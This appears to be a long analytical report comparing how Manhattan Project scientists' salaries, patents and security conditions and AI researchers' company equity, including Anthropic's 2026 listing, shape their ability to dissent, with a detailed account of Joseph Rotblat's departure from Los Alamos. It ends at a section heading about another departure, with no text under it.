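# Wartime Service and Company Equity: How Employment Shaped Dissent Among Atomic Scientists and AI Researchers

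## The two workplaces and what is being compared

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It recruited physicists, chemists and engineers from universities to work in secret for the United States Army. Eighty years later, another group of scientists, most of them employed by private companies, is building artificial intelligence systems that some of them consider dangerous. Commentators often compare the two groups because of what they made, but their employers also differ greatly. The physicists worked on salary for a government at war, while AI researchers work for firms that compete for customers and pay them partly in shares. An employer's terms affect what a scientist stands to lose by objecting to the work, and may affect whether the scientist comes to doubt it at all.

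### The Manhattan Project as an employer

The army joined the bomb project late. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and in October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, drafted with the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, saying that bombs might follow. Civilian committees then paid for university research for almost three years. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, writes that the army took over because the work needed secrecy and somebody who could build factories. The Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942. On 17 September it put Colonel Leslie Groves, who became a general six days later, in charge of the whole project, which eventually cost about $2.2 billion. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and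 bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. At the start of 1947 the army handed its plants and laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

Most of the money went into two factory sites. Oak Ridge, on 59,000 acres of Tennessee farmland, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Hanford, on nearly half a million acres of dry country in Washington State, made plutonium, an artificial element that could also fuel a bomb. The design for Hanford's reactors came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs from spring 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

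Groves commanded all this but employed few of the workers directly; companies and universities held the contracts and hired the staff. At Oak Ridge, Stone & Webster of Boston built the electromagnetic separation plant and Tennessee Eastman ran it. DuPont, the chemical company, took on Hanford. It accepted a fee of one dollar over its costs, promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government. Gosling attributes these terms to DuPont's concern for its public image, since critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. According to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont lent chemical engineers to Chicago in August and September 1942 for work that the army described only as very important, signed a first contract in October, and did not learn the nature of the plutonium programme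 until November.

The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, but nobody told its governing board, the Regents, what the laboratory was for. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, by Seidel, reports that the board's secretary, Robert Underhill, was told only that the laboratory would never have more than 250 staff or a budget above $7.5 million a year. The university's overhead charges on its wartime research contracts exceeded its expected costs by $2.5 million. It could set half of that against pension payments, and it returned the rest. Seidel concludes that the faculty who offered their services did so out of patriotism rather than for profit. He was writing at Los Alamos, which the university still ran, so he had some reason to think well of the arrangement, but his account of the years after 1945 is less flattering. The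 Regents wanted to give the laboratory back. Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley's most powerful physicist, wanted federal money for a new particle accelerator, which he got, and he helped persuade the university to keep the contract. Although the university had no shareholders, it still wanted things from the bomb programme.

The Manhattan Project also had internal rivalries. In the autumn of 1942, teams at Columbia, Berkeley and the University of Virginia were each backing a different way of separating uranium, and each knew that meetings in mid-November would decide which methods survived. Virginia's centrifuge lost. But the teams all drew on one budget, a committee settled the contest, and the losers had no other customer to try.

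The comparison with AI researchers concerns a small minority of the Manhattan Project's workers, chiefly the physicists, who knew what they were making and could have had a view about it. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The familiar figure of about 125,000 comes from a once-secret personnel report and counts only those employed at the peak in June 1944. Workers came and went constantly, and contractors made over 600,000 hires by the end of 1946. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand contractor staff at most, and some 1,800 enlisted soldiers with technical training worked beside them by the end of the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, a piece on why people joined, only project officials and top scientists knew the purpose of the work.

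Many of the atomic project's best-known scientists were refugees. Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller came from Hungary, Fermi from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany, and the Nuclear Museum calls the share of famous names who had fled the Axis "startling". According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, American-born nuclear physicists in 1939 were so unused to putting their science to military use that they hardly realised what there was to do, and a small group of foreigners around Szilard pushed for the project. The American professors arrived later, often with their students. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had just lost its own uranium project when Los Alamos began recruiting, and Wilson remembered a team "with lots of spirit and technique, but nothing to do", which signed up together. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* gives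 29 as the average age of the wartime scientists at Los Alamos.

These scientists had some bargaining power. Groves wanted them in uniform, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who were both working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought military rank and research mixed badly, and other recruits agreed. As a compromise, the University of California contract kept the laboratory civilian until at least January 1944, when the army expected to commission the scientists as officers, though it never did. Bacher joined but submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the army took over. Groves acknowledged that civilian scientists were free to choose their jobs and that most of the good ones already had war work elsewhere.

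### The AI companies

Nobody in AI has the authority that Groves had over the bomb project. A handful of companies build the most capable systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others in China. Their main AI products use large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and produce writing or code on request.

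The American companies have mixed origins. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and opened a for-profit arm in 2019, because computing on the scale it wanted cost more than donors would give. Microsoft invested a billion dollars that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's original backers, founded xAI in 2023. Because of these ties, researchers at rival companies often know each other.

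The AI companies sell fairly ordinary products. Individuals and businesses pay monthly subscriptions for chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Software firms pay by usage to build the same models into their own products, and programmers pay for tools that write and test code. Google and Meta also put their models into search and social media, where advertising pays for them. The companies compete on model quality and price, and for computing power and staff. A leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have given models away for others to run, which puts pressure on companies that charge for theirs.

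The AI companies have grown very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely repeated estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The company had roughly 770 employees a year after the release and has several thousand now. Anthropic went from a small founding group to a staff of thousands in about five years. Oak Ridge grew faster by headcount, but the army's figures include construction workers, while the AI companies leave much of that work to chip makers, builders and data-centre operators, whose employees are counted elsewhere. The Manhattan Project also had an end date of a kind, since it existed to produce a weapon for use in the war, whereas an AI company that releases a successful model starts on the next one.

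Competition has changed the research itself. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert described the change in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023. Companies that used to publish their ideas had begun to hold them back, and Lambert had heard that Google was folding many research projects into its Gemini models. People inside the closed laboratories were trying to estimate how long a new idea took to reach outsiders, and their guesses ranged from no time to 18 months. Lambert acknowledges that some of this is hearsay, but it describes an odd sort of secrecy, in which companies guarded their methods from rivals who were often close to finding them anyway.

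### Changing one's mind and acting on it

A scientist can come to believe that the work is wrong and keep doing it, so this report separates a change of mind from dissent. A *change of mind* is a revised private belief about whether the work is right or safe, even if the scientist never acts on it. *Dissent* is acting on a moral objection to one's own work, and it takes four forms: objecting inside the organisation, speaking to people outside it, organising with colleagues, and leaving.

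Suppose an engineer at an AI company decides that the model she is testing is unsafe, but she tells neither her manager nor a journalist, signs no letter, and keeps working. She has changed her mind but has not dissented. If she later moves to another firm for a shorter commute, she still has not dissented, because she did not leave over her objection to the model.

The distinction matters for evidence because an outsider can count departures but has to guess at beliefs. Bacher's resignation letter objected to army control of a laboratory and had nothing to do with the morality of the bomb, though the resignation alone could look like dissent. At the Hanford construction site, an average of 20 percent of the workforce turned over each month, and three workers resigned for every one the contractor discharged. Wellerstein lists the reasons given in the personnel report, which are illness, illness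 in the family, a move elsewhere, another job, bad working or living conditions, the armed forces, and wages. The percentages add up to 100, and none of the reasons is a moral objection. That tells us little about conscience at Hanford, since most of these workers had no idea what the plant was for, and "moved to another location", at 19 percent, could cover almost anything.

An employer might leave a scientist's doubts intact but discourage the scientist from acting on them, or it might make the doubts less likely to form. Pay could work in either way, and from outside the two would look the same, with everybody still at work. *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*, a physicist's opinion piece in Scientific American mainly about military funding of physics, states: "Thoughts without commensurate action effect no material change." That is true of the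 consequences, but private doubts still matter for understanding what an employer does to people.

Each form of dissent also depends on something different. Objecting inside requires a superior with the power to change course. Speaking outside requires listeners who can understand the matter and may lawfully hear it. Organising requires colleagues who know the same facts, and leaving is far easier with somewhere to go. A workplace can make one form of dissent easy and the others hard, so a single verdict on how "free" each group was would be of little use.

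### Why people draw the comparison

The usual argument for the analogy is that in both cases the people closest to a dangerous technology saw the danger first. Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University's Stern School of Business, makes this argument in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* He writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns "almost from the outset", saw the science advancing faster than society could set moral limits, and felt powerless to impose any. He sees AI researchers raising the same kind of alarm now, in the middle of a similar race.

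"Almost from the outset" overstates how early the physicists as a group objected. In 1939 and 1940, Szilard, Wigner and Teller feared a German bomb and urged a slow-moving government to start work on an American one. The best-known objections from inside the project date from 1944 and 1945.

Lambert is much warier of the analogy. He argues in Interconnects that the pressure on AI laboratories to compare themselves with the Manhattan Project adds confusion to an already tense time. The physicists had a definite target, but AI's builders cannot specify one, so a crash programme with a single goal makes little sense for AI. Bomb materials give off radiation that an inspector can detect, while training a powerful model looks much like any other heavy use of computers. Nuclear physics was open to relatively few people, whereas AI research spreads over the internet to anyone who wants to read it.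 Lambert also complained in 2023 that AI safety lacked specific measures of what would count as alarming. Several companies have since published danger thresholds, so that complaint is out of date, but the thresholds do not define an end goal for the field.

Posner describes the physicists as feeling impotent, which seems to contradict Lambert's view that scientists in those years had substantial political sway. Each account fits a different period, because the scientists had more say over whether the work began than over what became of it. Einstein's signature got Szilard's warning to the President and helped start the project. Gosling describes the scientists moving into a supporting role once the Corps of Engineers took over in 1942, and those at Chicago complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont.

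Lambert's most useful contrast is between the two groups' motives. He says many at the Manhattan Project saw the choice as succeeding or dying, while many AI researchers now press for success "even though we may hurt ourselves", driven by investment that depends on the technology becoming profitable. He is describing a mood and offers no survey to support it. If he is right, the reasons that kept the physicists at work cannot simply be applied to AI researchers, whose employers face commercial competitors rather than a wartime enemy.

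Two questions remain. The first is which of the two settings makes it harder to change one's mind about the work and to dissent in each of the four ways. The second is which of the questions the atomic scientists asked about their own motives and responsibility lose their force for someone at an AI company. For instance, some physicists asked whether the work should continue once Germany was beaten. Germany's surrender in May 1945 gave that question a date, but a researcher who carries on because of a rival company has no such date.

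## What each group was paid and what it owned

The government tried to ensure that scientists neither profited from war research nor lost money by it, so the physicists' salaries stayed close to what they had earned before. A few physicists also had a financial interest in the bomb project, because they held patents on parts of it and wanted to be paid for them. AI researchers earn salaries too, and many also own equity, meaning shares in their employer or rights to buy them.

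### Wartime salaries

Los Alamos paid younger scientists on a scale from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran American war research. The scale was based on their degrees and the years since they had earned them. Established scientists kept their old rate of pay under a principle called "no loss, no gain". Professors usually earned their salary over ten months, so the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of it for working all twelve. A professor who earned $4,000 at a university would have received $4,800, still $400 a month. The historian Roger Geiger finds the same principle in the government's contracts with universities.

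The rules caused a lot of irritation. Scientists from industry had earned more than professors and continued to do so. Technicians without degrees earned the going wage for their trade, often more than the young physicists they worked for. In June 1943 the personnel director drew up a salary scale with regular raises, but the army did not approve it until February 1944, and in the meantime the laboratory had no promotion system. The new scale offered no raises to people earning more than $400 a month. Nobody on the scientific staff received overtime pay, though many worked well beyond the official 48-hour week.

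These quarrels were about fairness between colleagues. A young physicist could resent a technician's pay without having a financial stake in how soon the bomb was ready or whether the army used it.

Senior people earned more. Szilard's papers, which include his contract with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and letters from the United States Engineer Office (1944), show that he became the laboratory's Chief Physicist in May 1943 at $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. At the other end of the scale, enlisted soldiers with technical training received army pay, and the only material reward they could earn for their work was military promotion. By May 1945, 29 percent of these soldiers at Los Alamos had college degrees. Their civilian colleagues lived on the site with their families, but the army had no quarters for married soldiers.

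Staff at Los Alamos also took a physical risk that their salaries did not reflect. Security rules stopped them from taking out new life insurance, and the project's accident policies did not cover radiation injuries that might take 10 or 15 years to appear. The government eventually deposited $1 million with the University of California to pay for injuries from special hazards listed in a secret letter. Each person could claim at most $10,000, less than a year of Szilard's salary.

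### Rewards other than money

Most of the men on the scientific and technical staff at Los Alamos were young enough to be drafted. The laboratory arranged deferments for them, which was awkward because it could not tell the draft authorities what the men were doing. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. The army then drafted the laboratory's youngest scientists and assigned them back to Los Alamos in uniform. For a healthy man of 25, a deferment that came with the job may well have mattered more than a raise.

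The colleagues were another attraction. Niels Bohr, the Danish founder of modern atomic theory, arrived in December 1943 under the name Nicholas Baker and found many of his former students already there. For a physicist just out of graduate school, few places in the world could have been as good for learning physics. President Roosevelt sent a letter of thanks in June 1943, which Oppenheimer read aloud to the staff.

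During the war, the laboratory would not even let its salaried scientists open accounts at the local bank, in case the bank ended up with a list of who worked there. Public recognition and career advancement came after August 1945. Donald Hornig, for example, who worked on the switch that set off the plutonium bomb's detonators, later became a prominent science administrator.

This gave the physicists a kind of stake in success. If the bomb had failed, they would have had little to show for two or three years of secret work. But nobody could put a price on that stake, and its value did not change from day to day.

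### The patents

Patents were the closest thing the physicists had to equity. Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, wanted the government to own every invention in the field, and Groves and Roosevelt supported him. Wellerstein reports in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that between 1942 and January 1947 the project's patent office recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 applications. It filed them secretly under a First World War law so that the government could claim ownership without publishing how the inventions worked. Employment contracts supported the policy. Clause 8 of Szilard's contract required him to hand over the rights to anything he invented on the job.

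The policy was only partly about saving money. According to the public broadcaster WVIA (2008), it also reflected worries that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, and that someone abroad might patent the same things first. Wellerstein argues in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that patents now look like an inadequate way to control an atomic bomb, but that they made more sense to officials who had no other law on atomic energy to rely on.

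Szilard was the scientist the government had most reason to worry about. He and Fermi had invented the nuclear reactor, and some of his inventions predated any government contract. WVIA says he wanted financial compensation for his earlier patent on the chain reaction. Wellerstein emphasises influence instead, saying Szilard hoped ownership would give him more say in how the army ran the project. The two accounts are compatible. Groves told Szilard to sign over his rights or leave, and Szilard decided he could do less from outside. Under an agreement dated 1 December 1943, the government paid him $15,417.60, about sixteen months' salary and roughly what he had spent on the work. When he raised the matter again after the war, the Atomic Energy Commission replied that his own lawyer had represented him in long negotiations and that it saw no reason to pay more.

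Groves therefore removed a possible source of bargaining power as well as a financial interest. A scientist who owned a patent on the reactor might have bargained over what the government did with reactors, which a salaried employee could not do. By Wellerstein's account, the patent programme was partly meant to prevent such bargaining.

Fermi's claim was more like a shareholder's. In Rome in the early 1930s, his group had found that slowing neutrons down made them much better at producing radioactive substances, and seven scientists received an American patent on the process in 1940. Both the wartime reactors and the later atomic industry depended on it. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes a long dispute between Fermi and the government over royalties for use of the process during and after the war. The claim grew stronger as the government built more reactors. Fermi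 therefore had a financial interest in the success of the first reactors while he was building them, even if he had no idea how much he would receive.

The Rome patent earned its seven inventors fairly little. After the war, Congress passed an atomic energy law that, according to Turchetti's paper on isotope patents, left existing patent owners able only to claim compensation from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission paid $300,000 for the Rome patent, according to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953). Split equally, that would have been about $43,000 per inventor before any legal costs.

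The chemists who first made and separated plutonium did better. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of the basic work before signing a government contract, so the inventors, the university's Regents and Bush all wanted the rights, and the argument lasted a decade. Wellerstein writes that the commission gave each inventor $100,000 in 1955, and that the university's president immediately wrote that the Regents were pleased to hear the inventors planned to give much of it back. Emilio Segrè, one of the inventors, recalled with some satisfaction that they gave the president nothing.

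A payment of $100,000 was nearly nine years of Szilard's wartime salary, although wages had risen a good deal by 1955. So a few of the project's scientists made a lot of money from their wartime work, but they had to claim it from the government, and they waited eight years or more after the war to learn what their claims were worth. Most inventors on the project got far less. The government received a patent on Hornig's switch in 1976, but when Wellerstein contacted him about the switch, Hornig could not recall anyone telling him about the patent.

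### How equity works

AI companies give many of their staff a financial interest in the company from the day they are hired. Young companies usually do this with options. An option is the right to buy a share later at an exercise price fixed on the day the company grants it. Suppose an employee receives 1,000 options with an exercise price of $1.30, and the shares are later worth $83 each. She can buy $83,000 worth of shares for $1,300, a gain of $81,700. If the company fails, she never uses the options and loses only the pay she might have had elsewhere. Larger companies more often promise the shares themselves, as restricted stock units, at no cost to the employee.

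Equity vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in stages. Under a common American schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after one year, known as the cliff, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly over the next three years. An employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not vested, so someone on this schedule who leaves after eleven months gets no equity.

Employees who own shares in a private company also can't easily sell them, because there is no open market, though companies sometimes arrange a sale. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in 2025 to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million a person. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. When the company listed in November 2026, it was worth more than twenty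 times as much.

A stock-market listing, or initial public offering, creates an open market for a company's shares, but insiders usually agree not to sell for a fixed period afterwards, typically three to six months. This agreement, called a lock-up, stops staff and early investors from flooding the market with shares in the first week.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. American law requires a company to publish detailed accounts before listing, so outsiders could see for the first time how much equity the staff of a leading AI company held.

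Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the main figures from the filing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. On that date, people with options to buy Anthropic shares at an average of $2.91 each had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion or so still depended on people staying. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counts around 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. He values them at more than $270 billion in total at the first day's closing price.

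When someone joined matters more than what job they did. Options granted up to the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports a New York Times estimate that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock once it vested. That estimate is roughly right, since $1 million covers about 770,000 shares at $1.30 each, and those are worth $64 million at $83 each. Administrators benefited too. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for someone to manage its leaders' calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

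Estimates of how many employees are now millionaires disagree. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent of the workforce, hold more than $1 million and that about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to a CNN report relayed by Mint. The research firm Sacra also arrives at roughly 2,800, but it is counting current and former employees with at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, so the two figures do not support each other. Both firms based their models on assumptions about when people joined, what they received and how much they had already sold. The filing does not give individual holdings, and Reuters could not verify either estimate.

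Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35 percent after a later set of results. Reuters reports that these are the results for the 2026 financial year, while Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they are the first quarterly results. The timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, taken from the prospectus, fits the Reuters version better, since its largest early release of shares follows the annual results. The seven founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

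After those two chances to sell, most staff will need a trading plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint reports that the minimum wait between making a plan and selling is 30 days, and that Anthropic is extending it to 60 days for many employees. Other technology companies mostly reserve such plans for senior executives. The rule guards against insider trading, but it also means that a researcher who becomes worried about the company might still own nearly all her shares two months later.

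### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also pays staff partly in equity and has let them sell some of it to investors while the company was private. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has filed confidentially for a listing. A confidential filing does not show the public what the staff own, so it gives no figure to compare with Anthropic's $119 billion. Because the two companies' structures are similar, OpenAI's researchers are probably in much the same position as Anthropic's, though any estimate of how much they have at stake is a guess.

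Nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind itself. Its researchers hold equity in Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly since 2004, so they can sell their shares soon after they vest. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, whereas Cameron describes Anthropic as one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, meaning that it has no other business. A slowdown in AI would presumably reduce the value of Alphabet's shares too, but by less than Anthropic's. Two researchers doing the same work at the two companies could therefore have quite different amounts of money at stake in continued AI progress.

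### What a slowdown would cost

Imagine a researcher with a salary of $500,000 and $20 million in her employer's shares, all of it vested. The company decides to delay its next model for safety reasons, or the government makes it do so, and the share price falls by a quarter. She loses $5 million, which is ten years' pay. The general sum is simple:

years of pay lost = (value of shares × fractional fall in price) ÷ annual salary

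Her holding is hypothetical but plausible. Divided evenly among 5,300 employees, Anthropic's $119 billion of option gains would be about $22 million each, though the actual distribution is very uneven and former employees hold part of the total. On her salary, a recent recruit with $1 million in shares would lose the equivalent of six months' pay in the same fall, and an early employee with $100 million would lose fifty years' worth.

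Options can make the loss steeper for people who joined late. If the share price falls by a quarter, from $83 to $62.25, someone with options at 52 cents loses almost exactly the same proportion as a shareholder. Someone with options at $70 loses their entire gain of $13 a share.

Selling shares only partly reduces the exposure. If the researcher sold 10 percent of her shares on the first day and another 35 percent at the next opportunity, and the price stayed the same, she would have $11 million left in the company. A fall of a quarter would then cost her $2.75 million, or five and a half years' pay. Ordinary trading can produce losses on this scale even without a slowdown. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 percent in early trading the day after the listing, which would have cut the value of a $20 million holding by $2 million.

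The ten-year figure is easy to misread, because the researcher would still have $15 million and would lose the $5 million whoever caused the slowdown. If speaking out raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, her expected loss would be $50,000, or about five weeks' pay. That is a modest sum to give up for a moral objection, although she could lose other things by speaking. The full $5 million matters more as a reason for her to hope that no slowdown is necessary, since a necessary one would make her much poorer whatever she said.

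The holding also doesn't give her the kind of influence Szilard wanted from his patents. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so $20 million is less than 0.002 percent of the company. That is too little to give her any real say in the decisions that affect the value of her shares.

A salaried physicist would have lost no pay from a similar delay. If the plutonium had arrived a year late, Szilard would have earned another $11,400. His contract let the laboratory dismiss him on a month's notice if the government cancelled the project or once the work was finished, so he could have lost his job whether the project was cancelled or finished on time.

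## Leaving: what it cost then and what it costs now

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had little financial reason to stay, since the good ones could find war work elsewhere for similar pay. But leaving could still cause them trouble. When the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, the security staff suspected him of spying and ordered him to hide his reasons, and his research notes disappeared on the way home. An AI researcher who resigns today is unlikely to face any of that, but may give up millions of dollars in unvested equity.

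### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat first told his story in public forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He wrote that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", though he did not think them unimportant. He gave some of them in later interviews. The most detailed is the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin.

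In February 1939, while still in Poland, Rotblat found that uranium atoms release spare neutrons when they split, and realised that this could start a chain reaction fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make such weapons. He moved to Liverpool that year to work with James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. On a visit home in August, he showed his calculations to his professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he ought to work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no errors in them. He said he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience.

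Germany invaded Poland two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool. He soon decided that Britain needed a bomb so it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one, and he took the idea to Chadwick. He later thought he had felt more responsible for the work than colleagues who had been recruited did, because he had started it himself.

Chadwick went to America in 1943 as head of the British team. Under the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, only British subjects could join, so several refugees on the team took British nationality almost overnight. Rotblat refused because he meant to go home to Poland, and Groves made an exception for him.

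Rotblat lodged with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos, and Groves sometimes came to dinner. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled Groves remarking one evening in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt the remark betrayed an ally. His unease grew through talks with Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race he expected between East and West.

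Rotblat's memory of the dinner is not exact. In 1985 he admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's words, and in 1989 he remembered Groves describing this as one purpose of the project, a weaker claim. He also said he had arrived in January, but Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), noted that Groves's appointment book shows Rotblat visiting Groves's Washington office on 25 February, on his way to New Mexico. Norris thinks the dinner was probably in the last week of March. He adds that Rotblat stayed another eight months, so the remark alone can't explain why he left.

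Rotblat gave more weight to the news about Germany. Soon after he arrived, the size of the American effort convinced him that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb before they lost the war, but he could not rule out a shortcut. In October 1944 Chadwick, who saw intelligence reports, told him that Germany was not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat said he wanted to leave. The date surprised Sherwin, because the Allied mission that searched Europe for German atomic research found firm proof only later that autumn. Rotblat insisted the date was right and said that intelligence officers had earlier information. Whatever the exact date, he had lost faith in his reason for being there months before he acted.

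As a member of the British team, Rotblat needed Chadwick's agreement to leave, rather than Oppenheimer's. Chadwick did not share his views and warned that his departure would cause trouble with the Americans. The security staff also had to release him, and their chief of intelligence, Peer de Silva, showed Chadwick a thick file. Agents had followed Rotblat for months and concluded that he planned to fly from England to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

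The agents had based this story on his visits to a young woman in Santa Fe. Rotblat said he had been helping her through a difficult time and that Chadwick had approved the visits, though they broke a security rule. The agents had written down dates and places, and he could show that some of them were impossible. De Silva accepted that the file was worthless.

He still ordered Rotblat to tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland and whom he had not heard from in a long time. This was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. Chadwick helped him load a box of his research notes and letters onto the train from Washington to New York, but the box was missing when he arrived, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

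Rotblat at least had somewhere to go. He asked to return to the University of Liverpool, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of another recorded interview. He moved into the medical uses of nuclear physics and spent the rest of his academic career there. He also helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. Leaving did not ruin him, but nobody outside a small circle knew why he had left, so we can't tell from his later success how an open objector would have fared.

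### Why the others stayed

Many scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he wondered why they did not leave when he did. The most common answer he heard was curiosity about whether the theoretical calculations were right. These scientists thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to work against its further use once peace came. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared taking a stand alone would damage their careers.

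Rotblat thought these people together were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide what to do with their work. In his later interview with the National Security Archive, he said reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners of war had changed many people's minds about using the bomb. He believed Oppenheimer would probably have agreed with him if the war had not affected his judgement.

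Rotblat's list is useful but not very firm evidence. He could not discuss his decision at Los Alamos after he announced it, so he relied on earlier conversations and on others long after the war. By then people had good reason to prefer some explanations to others. Curiosity is easier to admit to than fear for one's career, so the career group may have been larger than he realised. His view of the silent majority has even less support, since people who never raised moral doubts with him might still have had them.

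Curiosity and the hope of saving lives also gave people reasons to delay acting. The test took place only three weeks before Hiroshima, so anyone who waited for it had very little time left to influence how the government used the bomb. Those who waited for the war to end were too late to influence that decision.

Of these reasons, only the worry about careers is about what an employer or profession could do to someone who objected. It is also the closest to a modern researcher's worry about equity, although a physicist could not calculate how much his career would suffer.

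### Was Rotblat the only one?

John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat for the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the American-British project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also describes him as the only one who left for moral reasons. Holdren had dealt with Rotblat himself. As a board member of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he had pressed Rotblat to write the 1985 essay and agreed to do him a favour in return.

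Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, challenges this story and argues that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves did not want people taking what they knew about the bomb to other countries after the war. In December 1944 he was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada and wanted to see their old boss in Paris, a known Communist. Chadwick could make his own life easier by removing non-British members of the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

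The dispute could explain why Chadwick let Rotblat go in December, but not why Rotblat asked to leave, if he first asked in October. The October date comes from his own memory 45 years later, so it does not settle the matter. Brown's point about personal reasons is also fair. Rotblat had a wife in occupied Poland, and by his own account the cover story was partly true. He could have wanted to leave both for her sake and on moral grounds, and even he would have found the two hard to separate. Brown also notes that for some years afterwards Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein still regards Rotblat's ethical convictions as deep and obvious, and the evidence supports treating his departure as dissent.

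It is harder to be sure that Rotblat was the only one. His official reason for leaving was a family matter, so anyone counting moral objections from official reasons would have missed him. He did not publish the real reason until 1985, and he told Sherwin that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about it. Another scientist could have left for the same reason and never told anyone. Most accounts of his life say that he was the only scientist to leave for this reason, but he is only the only one known to have done so.

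### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

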